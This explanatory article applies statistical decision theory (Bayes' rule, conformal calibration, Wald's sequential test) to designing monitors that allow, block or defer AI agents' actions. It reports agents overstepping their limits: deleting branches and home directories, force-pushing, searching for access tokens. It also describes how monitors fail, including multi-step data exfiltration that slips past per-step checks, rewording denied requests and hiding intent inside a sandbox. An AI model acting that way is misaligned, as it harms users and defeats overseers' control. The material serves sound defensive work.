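# When an AI action monitor should decide now and when it should gather more evidence

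## What the monitor chooses between and what each mistake costs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. An action monitor is a separate system that judges what the agent proposes to do, or has just done, and can intervene. Its judgement is uncertain, and gathering more evidence is often possible but has drawbacks, so its designer has to settle when it should decide on the evidence it has and when it should wait for more. Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and others developed tests for wartime quality control that stop as soon as the data are clear enough. People who guard computer networks and card payments face the same kind of problem.

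Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small incident that illustrates the choice. It comes from a log Anthropic keeps of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than the user wanted. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Some exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select among them and issued a command to delete the matches.

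A monitor that sees this command before it runs can allow it, which deletes the branches, or block it, which leaves the agent to find another way or give up. It can also defer, which means holding the command while it gathers more evidence. It might ask the user which branches they had in mind, check whether the work on them exists elsewhere, or pass the question to a stronger model. The reviewer is the person or model that receives a deferred action. Anthropic's monitor would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

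Several recent monitors have a third outcome besides allowing or blocking an action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard model for agents that operate computers in offices, sorts each action into execute, ask or refuse. The argument for ask is that a guard with only two labels sends every uncertain case to the user, who then learns to approve alerts without checking them. *DreamGuard* (2026) has pass, hold and block, and uses hold only when the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps.

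### Holding an action and letting it run

A monitor can defer in two ways, which have different downsides. It can hold the action until a person or system decides whether to allow it. Or it can let the action run while leaving its judgement of the agent open, which can be called pass and watch.

Claude Code, for example, can hold an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, an operator can attach a custom check that runs before each tool call and returns allow, deny, ask or defer. If the check returns "defer", the tool does not run, the agent's turn ends, and the session stays on disk until the operator's program resumes it. The hold has no time limit, although by default Claude Code deletes stored sessions after 30 days. While the action is on hold it can't cause harm, but the task makes no progress.

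By contrast, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for agents that customers build on its models, which reviews their reasoning and actions while they keep working. The system can stop some conversations when it finds a problem, but an action may already have completed by then, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Letting an action pass and watching what follows can also come with a deadline. SecurityWeek reports that responders at one AI developer must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

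For the branch deletion, pass and watch is close to useless, since watching the agent afterwards does not restore the branches. It looks more useful in another incident from Anthropic's log, where an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic's monitor blocks that as well, but the search by itself may do little damage, and what the agent does with a token it finds would reveal a good deal about whether to trust it.

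The two forms also rely on different evidence. A held action has no consequences to observe, so new evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a reviewer, a second model, or a check of the repository's state. With pass and watch, the evidence comes from the agent's later behaviour. This takes none of the reviewer's time until something looks wrong, but harm can occur while the monitor watches. Delay cost is everything lost because a decision comes later, including both stalled work and harm done in the meantime.

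### The rule for a monitor that must decide now

Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on what the monitor would do without it. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a miss (letting a harmful action through) and a loss of 1 to a false alarm (blocking a harmless one), in whatever unit the operator likes.

| | Action is harmful | Action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 1 |

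Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Allowing it has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − *p*). Blocking is the cheaper choice when

100 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* / (1 − *p*) > 1/100.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the odds of harm, so the monitor should block when those odds exceed 1 to 100, which is a probability of 1 in 101, or just under 1%. A monitor that is 98% sure an action is harmless should therefore still block it, because a 2% chance of harm is above that threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle for classifiers, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even if another answer is more likely to be true.

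Only the ratio of the two costs matters to the threshold. If a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should block when the odds of harm are above 1 to 1,000. The figures here are illustrative, but the low cost of a false alarm has some basis in practice. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another path, so the mistake costs about one retry. Losing a colleague's unmerged work could easily cost more than a hundred retries. The zero cost for a correct block is a simplification, since the user may still have to sort out what the agent was trying to do.

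### How evidence moves the odds

The monitor needs a value for *p*, and Bayes' rule supplies it. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of harm before the evidence. Without more specific information, they come from the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is doing harm than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, provided each new ratio accounts for what the monitor already knew. Even a confident second opinion has a ratio of 1 if it only repeats the first.

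Suppose now that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of one million actions, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. The formula gives the same answer. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives odds of roughly 1 to 11, or about 8%.

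The odds that a flagged action is harmful, 1 to 11, are far above the threshold of 1 to 100. If the monitor has to decide now, it should therefore block every action it flags, although eleven of every twelve blocks will be mistaken. It should allow the rest, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged actions is harmful. The total loss over the million actions is then 19,990, with 9,990 from false alarms and 10,000 from the 100 misses. The loss would be 100,000 if the monitor allowed everything and 999,000 if it blocked everything. Deferral could reduce either kind of mistake, because a second look at flagged actions can remove false alarms, and continued watching of agents whose actions have not been flagged can catch misses.

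The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per sequence of actions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts per sequence, defining false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If a monitor has a 1% chance of falsely flagging each action, independent of the others, it will flag something in about 40% of harmless 50-action sessions.

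### Base rates in practice

The calculation has been familiar in computer security since around 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to alarms on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, since 58% of alarms would still be real at the lower false-alarm rate.

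Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector is. This conclusion rests partly on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested to Axelsson that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, and the site and its intrusion rate were hypothetical. The conclusion also assumes that a person has to check each alarm. If a false alarm only triggers one automatic retry, as in the loss table above, a much larger share of false alarms is acceptable.

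The same arithmetic applies to detectors of hijacked AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. In test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers also tested their own detectors on finished sessions. One, a simple statistical model of which tools the agent called and how it behaved, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and falsely flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and if 0.1% are, only 0.4% of its alerts are correct.

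The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which raises prior odds of an attack from 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 250. If allowing an attack carries a loss of 100 and stopping a harmless session a loss of 1, a monitor that must decide now should allow the session despite the flag. The flag would need a ratio of at least 10 to change that decision. The ratio also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. Abbasi and colleagues found that the same detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The ratio is therefore about 6.5 for ordinary sessions and about 2 for hard negatives.

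Stronger monitors do better. Anthropic tested one that wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 200. If 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, about one block in six would be right. The ratio is approximate because it rests on only 52 harmful cases, but it is clearly large enough to justify blocking under the 100-to-1 losses.

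The idea of deferring a decision when harm is rare is also old. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) notes that acting on every intrusion signal is costly when hackers are few, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It therefore computes how long to wait after a signal before acting. The best waiting time is hard to use in many situations, but in simulations a simplified version did better than two common practices: applying Bayes' rule without waiting, and acting after a fixed number of signals.

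### Four views of when to wait

There are four main positions on whether an action monitor should wait in this way. The first is to decide once, by applying a threshold to the evidence at hand, with the threshold set by how bad each kind of mistake would be. The second is to use a sequential test, in which the monitor observes again after each observation unless the accumulated evidence has crossed a boundary, at which point it stops and decides. The third is to run another check only if its result could change the decision and its expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of running it. The fourth is to fix the rule in advance, on the grounds that an opponent who wants a harmful action to pass and can choose its timing or form will exploit any monitor that waits.

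The right choice depends largely on the case. Waiting helps only if later evidence is informative. If an agent's next ten actions would look the same whether or not it was doing harm, their likelihood ratios are all close to 1 and waiting for them gains nothing. The delay also has to be acceptable, as it is when a deletion is on hold and nobody needs it before morning, but not when the deletion runs while the monitor watches. Asking a reviewer helps only if the reviewer knows something the monitor does not, or at least pays attention, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also matters whether the agent is trying to evade the monitor, because likelihood ratios measured on honest mistakes are of little use against an agent that behaves well until the one harmful action.

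## Deciding on a single look

The simplest policy for an action monitor is to judge each action once, before it runs, and either allow or block it. This suits actions that do all their harm at once. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining that the model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, to create a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened most often when the agent ran with full access, without automatic review or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what the agent can touch).

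As with the branch deletion, watching the agent afterwards would not have helped. Holding the command could have saved the files, but a long task can contain hundreds of commands, and someone has to review each one that is held. A monitor that recognised the mistake could have refused the command immediately.

### The best use of the evidence at hand

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to make the best decision from a fixed body of evidence. Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most a certain share of harmless actions. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, within that limit, a monitor catches the most harmful actions by flagging every action whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff.

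The reasoning resembles spending a budget. Each kind of evidence the monitor flags uses up some of the false-alarm allowance and catches some of the harm. The likelihood ratio is the harm caught per unit of allowance, so the monitor should flag the evidence with the highest ratio first and continue until the allowance runs out. In this invented example, a monitor sorts actions by how suspicious they look:

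| Signs of harm | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Moderate | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |

With an allowance of 1%, the monitor should flag only cases with strong signs, which catches 60% of harmful actions. If it instead used the 1% to flag a ninth of the moderate cases, it would catch about 3%. With an allowance of 10%, it can flag both groups and catch 90%.

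The 100-to-1 losses lead to a rule of the same form. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the cutoff is again a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the monitor in the table should block only on strong signs. An operator needs the losses and the base rate to set this cutoff, but can set Neyman and Pearson's from a limit on false alarms, without knowing how common harm is.

Most monitors produce a score instead of a likelihood ratio, and block an action when the score is above a threshold. This works just as well if a higher score always goes with a higher ratio, even if the score is not a probability. But a score can rank cases well overall and still be of little use when few false alarms are allowed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations to predict whether it would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. One monitor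 gave a harmful attempt a higher score than a harmless one about 92% of the time. With the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once. The threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, and these have little effect on the 92% figure, which is an average over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases. The test was small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

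The lemma also treats the evidence as fixed, so it does not settle whether the monitor should collect more. Justifying a single look requires a separate argument that more evidence would not be worth the wait.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

To apply the lemma directly, an operator must know how scores are distributed among harmless actions. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set a threshold from examples instead. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious and the operator wants false alarms on at most 1% of harmless actions.

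1. Collect a calibration set, here 999 actions that people have labelled harmless and that played no part in building the monitor. Score each one.
2. Choose a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Here the loss is 1 if the monitor flags a harmless action and 0 if it does not. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so the loss never increases.
3. Correct for the limited sample. At each possible threshold, count the flagged calibration cases, *k*, and add one, as if the next action were certain to be a false alarm. The corrected rate is (*k* + 1) / (999 + 1).
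4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the corrected rate is no more than 1%, since a lower threshold catches more harm.

The condition (*k* + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01 allows at most nine flags, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. The monitor flags anything above it.

This works because, if the next harmless action comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score. The monitor flags it only if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, which would put it in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. Tied scores can only lower that chance. The same limit holds for a poor monitor, though it misses more harm.

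The correction matters most when examples are scarce. With fewer than 99 harmless cases, the corrected rate is above 1% even if the monitor flags none of them, so the monitor can meet a 1% limit only by never flagging anything. An operator can limit misses in the same way, by calibrating on harmful cases and choosing the highest threshold that meets the target, but harmful cases are harder to find. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real cases of overreach. Those would be enough for a 10% limit on misses, which would allow four misses among the 52, but too few for any limit below about 2%.

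The procedure cannot directly minimise the total loss from both kinds of mistake. Raising the threshold reduces the loss on harmless actions but increases it on harmful ones, so the total can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method's expected loss can then be close to the maximum. The operator therefore has to choose the 1% target on other grounds, such as how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

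### Control on average and control at high confidence

The 1% in this example is an average over both the next action and the calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An operator has only one calibration set. If the harmless actions in it happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the false-alarm rate will stay above 1% until somebody recalibrates. With nine flags allowed among 999 calibration cases, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a true false-alarm rate above 1%.

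*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee by replacing the corrected rate with an upper confidence bound on the true rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the target for at most 5% of calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee fails only if the operator happens to draw a bad calibration set.

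The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which would let more harm through. An exact version of the rule that Gao uses would allow only four flags among the 999 cases, so the false-alarm rate would average 0.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept. The operator would also need at least 299 harmless cases, instead of 99, for any threshold to qualify.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* recommends the high-confidence version when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. For an action monitor, those two conditions are hard to meet together. Limiting false alarms hardly requires 95% confidence if each one causes only a single retry. Misses are far more serious, but the harmful examples needed to calibrate for them are scarce.

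### When deployment differs from calibration

Both guarantees assume that the actions the monitor will judge resemble those in the calibration set. Control on average requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the method but keeps this condition, and any trained model used to compute the loss must stay fixed. A new agent model, a new set of tools, or an opponent who changes tactics after the calibration can break exchangeability.

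In Gao's test, two thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred less than once in 500 tries.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one case, because actions from the same session are not independent examples. If the limit is meant to apply to sessions, each harmless session should enter the calibration set once, with its highest score.

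A monitor can stay within a valid overall error limit and still fail where failures matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email, and aims to limit how often a monitor allows a field that an attacker has altered. Fields that set an action's destination made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit across all fields could permit violations in about 8% of destinations. In one benchmark, a monitor with an overall limit of 10% kept violations to 2.9% of all fields while allowing every destination field that had been attacked. Setting a separate threshold for each type of field solved this for destinations but not for credentials, because no calibration set contained more than 22 credential fields, too few to support a 1% limit.

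### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows how a single look works in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the review system OpenAI released for it in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything outside those limits. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. At release, this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning.

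OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists what triggers a review: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, certain calls to external tools, and visits to new websites. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context but rarely does, so it usually decides using only the context it already has.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

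OpenAI measured the two kinds of mistake on different data. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Dangerous actions are too rare in real traffic to test on, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them.

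If the users were right to approve those requests, the false-alarm rate is 0.9% and a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 100. The ratio is rough because it combines real and synthetic cases and because users often approve requests without looking closely. As with the earlier flag, whose ratio was 90, denying is right at the 100-to-1 losses even though most denials would be mistaken.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that frequent holds make users less safe. Some users respond by giving the agent full access, and others write permanent exceptions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. A monitor that decides at once may therefore provide more oversight than one that waits for a person, because people are less likely to switch it off.

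### Why a cheap refusal weakens the case for waiting

When Auto-review denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer route or ask the user. Inside OpenAI, Codex then found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Anthropic uses the same approach in Claude Code under the name "deny-and-continue", and made this kind of automatic review the default for most of its individual and team plans in August 2026.

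Once the monitor has enough evidence to block an action, holding it for review can help only if the action turns out to be harmless. Even a perfect answer from a reviewer would save no more than the loss from one mistaken block, which is 1 in the running example. If that loss is a few seconds of an agent's time, a hold that stalls the task for an hour wastes far more time than it could save. When mistaken blocks do little harm, it is also reasonable to block on weaker evidence.

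The argument assumes that the agent has another way to do the job. When the blocked action is the only way, the agent has to ask the user, as it did after three of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, and the refusal becomes a hold. Repeated mistaken refusals can also stop the whole task. Codex aborts its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code turns to the user after three in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Without these limits, an agent could keep rewording a harmful request until the monitor let it through.

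Keeping the loss from refusals low also does little about harmful actions that the monitor has already judged safe. In the earlier example of a million actions, 100 misses accounted for half the total loss. A lower threshold would catch some of them, but the monitor would need more evidence to catch the rest.

### Harm spread over many steps

A common objection to single looks is that an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a temporary folder, compresses them, renames the archive and uploads it to an outside server. Suppose also that the prior odds of theft are 1 to 999, and that each step is twice as likely if the agent is stealing data as if it is not, even given the earlier steps. A monitor that evaluates each step in isolation gets odds of about 1 to 500 every time and allows all four.

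Defenders of single looks reply that the monitor should decide on each action immediately, but should take the transcript into account. It then multiplies the ratios from each step. After three steps the odds are about 1 to 125, still below the 1-to-100 threshold. The upload raises them to about 1 to 62, so the monitor blocks it.

Auto-review works roughly this way. Its reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. On a hard benchmark of complete agent runs, it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of them. That figure counts a rejection anywhere in the run, including one that comes after the damage. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also provides some support, because one fixed threshold was competitive with sequential tests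 in its experiments.

How much of the transcript to show is less clear. Anthropic's monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's own messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach, possibly because the agent's account biased its judgement. But without them, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. The monitor also loses context when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's transcript shows the first agent's instructions in place of the user's, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a separate check when an agent delegates.

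Reading a transcript can't prevent steps that have already run. If copying the records to a shared folder was the breach, blocking the upload comes too late. Auto-review also never checks actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or send the reviewer a request that looks benign.

Sometimes the transcript lacks the decisive evidence. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions its monitor had allowed, it found that in most cases the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the code's shared history. Rereading the request would not settle whether the user meant to allow that. The monitor could ask the user, but it would have to hold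 the action until the user replied.

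## Gathering evidence until it crosses a boundary

An agent that is quietly collecting credentials may set off a weak warning every few actions. Harmless agents occasionally set off the same warning, so only its frequency distinguishes the two. A monitor that reads the transcript can combine these warnings, but it still has to allow or block at every step. A sequential test adds the option of postponing judgement and observing again.

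The sequential probability ratio test grew out of a complaint about naval gunnery trials. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard procedure fixed the number of firings beforehand, for example at 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, of the government's Statistical Research Group, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald published the resulting theory, with this test as its central method, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

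### The running sum and its two boundaries

The monitor keeps a running sum that starts at zero. After each action, it computes the likelihood ratio of what it observed and adds the ratio's natural logarithm to the sum, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios together. Evidence of harm raises the sum and evidence of harmlessness lowers it. The monitor raises an alarm if the sum reaches an upper boundary, clears the session if the sum falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise observes another action.

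The agent usually keeps working while the monitor gathers evidence, so this is a form of pass and watch. The same arithmetic applies when the monitor holds an action and runs one check after another on it.

Wald derived the boundaries from two targets, a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) contain a short proof that these boundaries limit the error rates. Suppose the upper boundary is a likelihood ratio of 95. Every sequence of observations that ends in an alarm is then at least 95 times as probable in a harmful session as in a harmless one. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that the same is true of alarms overall. The probability of an alarm in a harmful session cannot exceed 1, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 1/95, or about 1.05%.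 The same reasoning at the lower boundary limits the miss rate.

The formulas are approximate because the sum usually jumps a little past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. The extra evidence tends to push error rates below their targets. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with targets of 5% and 10% and found error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. The gap was large because each observation was very informative, and the average test needed only 1.6 of them. Wald concluded that the approximate boundaries cause no appreciable increase in either error rate, though the test may take more observations than necessary.

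### A test with a weak flag

Suppose a monitor raises a weak flag on 30% of the actions in a harmful session and 5% of those in a harmless one, and each flag is independent of the others.

| | Harmful session | Harmless session | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 30% | 5% | +1.79 |
| No flag | 70% | 95% | −0.31 |

With targets of 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the upper boundary is ln(0.95 / 0.01) = 4.55 and the lower one is ln(0.05 / 0.99) = −2.99. Two flags are never enough for an alarm, since they add only 3.58. Three flags in the first five actions are enough, and so are four in the first twelve. The monitor needs at least ten actions to clear a session, and ten are enough only if none of them are flagged.

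The average number of actions in the test equals the average final sum divided by the average change per action, a result known as Wald's identity. In a harmful session, the average change is 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31, or about 0.32. The test ends near 4.55 in 95% of these sessions and near −2.99 in the other 5%, for an average of 4.18. Dividing 4.18 by 0.32 gives about 13 actions. In a harmless session, the sum falls by an average of 0.20 per action and ends at −2.91 on average, which takes about 15 actions.

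These averages leave out the overshoot. An exact calculation gives about 15 actions for both kinds of session, with 0.5% false alarms and 4.6% misses. To meet the same targets with a fixed number of actions, the monitor would have to watch 33 and raise an alarm if it saw six or more flags. The sequential test needs fewer than half as many observations on average, because most sessions reach a boundary well before action 33.

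Fifteen actions may still be far too many. If the damage comes at action 5, the test raises an alarm in time in only 16% of harmful sessions, even if the monitor can use the flag on action 5 and stop that action before it runs. Loosening the false-alarm target from 1% to 5% raises that share to about 35%.

Better evidence helps more than looser boundaries. A single block from Anthropic's monitor has a likelihood ratio of roughly 200, which would be enough to cross the upper boundary. A sequential test can therefore act as fast as a single look when the evidence is strong. It improves on a single look when the evidence is weak and the harm develops slowly enough to leave time for gathering more.

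### The shortest test on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test whose false-alarm and miss rates are both no higher than this one's needs at least as many observations on average, in both harmful and harmless sessions. The lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong. It means that a test with error rates this low can't reach a verdict faster on average in harmful sessions, even by taking longer over harmless ones.

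The theorem has several conditions:

- There are exactly two hypotheses, and each fully specifies the probability of every observation. In the example, the monitor has to know the 30% and the 5%.
- Given the type of session, the observations are independent and all have the same distribution.
- The upper boundary is above zero and the lower one below it, so the test takes at least one observation.
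- The quantity minimised is the average number of observations. An individual session can take much longer, and the theorem does not consider whether some observations are slower or more expensive than others.

Some real sessions fit neither of the two types the test assumes. If an unusual but harmless session triggers flags on 15% of its actions, the sum has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 30 actions on average and raises an alarm about 40% of the time. The 1% target does not apply to such a session because it assumes a 5% flag rate.

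The test also assumes that a session is harmful from its first action or not at all. If an agent turns harmful at action 30, the monitor has usually cleared the session by then. Methods such as CUSUM and e-processes address this problem.

### When each observation has a cost

The 1% and 5% targets were arbitrary. An operator who can assign a loss to each kind of mistake and to each observation can calculate the boundaries instead. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best policy for a general version of this problem, in which the decision-maker can stop and act or take another observation. They gave explicit solutions for the case with two actions and the same loss for every observation.

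Let *p* be the current probability that the session is harmful and *c* the loss from one more observation. The monitor can now allow, block, or observe again. Allowing has an expected loss of 100*p* and blocking has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, as before. Observing again has an expected loss of *c* + E[*J*(*p*′)].

Here *p*′ is the probability after the next observation, and E takes the average over what that observation might be. *J* is the value function, which gives the expected loss from this point on if the monitor always makes the best choice:

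*J*(*p*) = min{100*p*, 1 − *p*, *c* + E[*J*(*p*′)]}

*J* appears on both sides because the monitor will face the same three choices after the next observation. A computer can solve the equation by guessing the loss from continuing, then recalculating it until it stops changing.

In the solution, the monitor always allows the action when *p* is low, blocks it when *p* is high, and observes again in a single band between the two. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* explains why. If the monitor is already certain, another observation adds *c* to the loss without changing the decision, so stopping is best at both ends. For any fixed plan of observing and deciding, the expected loss is a straight line in *p*. The loss from the best plan is the lowest of many such lines at each *p*, so it forms a curve that bends downwards. This curve can be lower than the losses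 from both allowing and blocking only over one continuous range.

The band can also be empty. The expected loss of deciding now is highest at *p* = 1/101, where it is 0.99 for both allowing and blocking. Even a perfect observation could save no more than that, so observing is never worthwhile if it adds a loss of 0.99 or more. Under these losses, that rules out any observation that adds as much loss as a false alarm.

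Even an observation that adds much less loss may not be worth making when harm is rare. Suppose an observation adds a loss of 0.05 and 1 session in 1,000 is harmful. Allowing the session has an expected loss of only 0.10. About 5% of sessions would show the weak flag on the first look, which would raise the probability of harm to 0.6% and the expected loss from allowing to 0.60. Even if later checks removed all of that loss and added none of their own, the flag would save about 0.03 on average. That is less than the 0.05 the observation adds, so the monitor should allow the session without looking. An automatic flag that takes almost no compute could still be worth using.

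QuantEcon solved an example with a penalty of 25 for either mistake and 1.25 for each observation. The best policy is to keep observing while the probability is between about 26% and 79%. In simulations where the first hypothesis was true, this policy took 2.8 observations on average and gave the right answer 80% of the time. Doubling the penalty per observation led to quicker decisions and more mistakes.

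The resources the monitor has already used do not matter when it decides whether to gather more evidence, because it cannot recover them. According to the lecture notes, a good policy should rarely run so long that the burden of its observations outweighs the harm of a mistake. If it does, one more observation may still be worthwhile.

This policy is also a sequential probability ratio test. The probability of harm rises with the running sum, so the two edges of the band correspond to two fixed boundaries on the sum. Conversely, Wald and Wolfowitz showed that every sequential probability ratio test is the best policy for some combination of losses, penalty per observation and prior probability, and used this result to prove their theorem.

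### Why the band narrows before a deadline

The boundaries stay fixed only if the monitor can keep observing indefinitely. An action monitor often can't, because the user needs an answer or the agent is about to do something irreversible. The next table shows when the monitor should stop, depending on how many more looks it can take. It uses the weak flag again, with losses of 100 and 1 and a further loss of 0.05 per look.

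| Looks left | Allow if the probability of harm is below | Block if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33% | 2.03% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.61% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.27% |
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

A session with a 2% probability of harm has odds of harm of 1 to 49. One look without a flag lowers the odds to about 1 to 66, which is still above the threshold of 1 to 100. A monitor with one look left would therefore block the session whatever the result, so the look would be wasted. Three looks without a flag would lower the odds to about 1 to 122, low enough to allow the session. Looking is therefore only just worthwhile if the monitor has three looks left. If it has one or two, it is better to block at once.

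Extra opportunities to look can't hurt, since the monitor can ignore them. The expected loss from continuing is therefore lowest when many looks remain and rises as they run out. The losses from allowing or blocking immediately don't change, so continuing is best over a smaller and smaller range.

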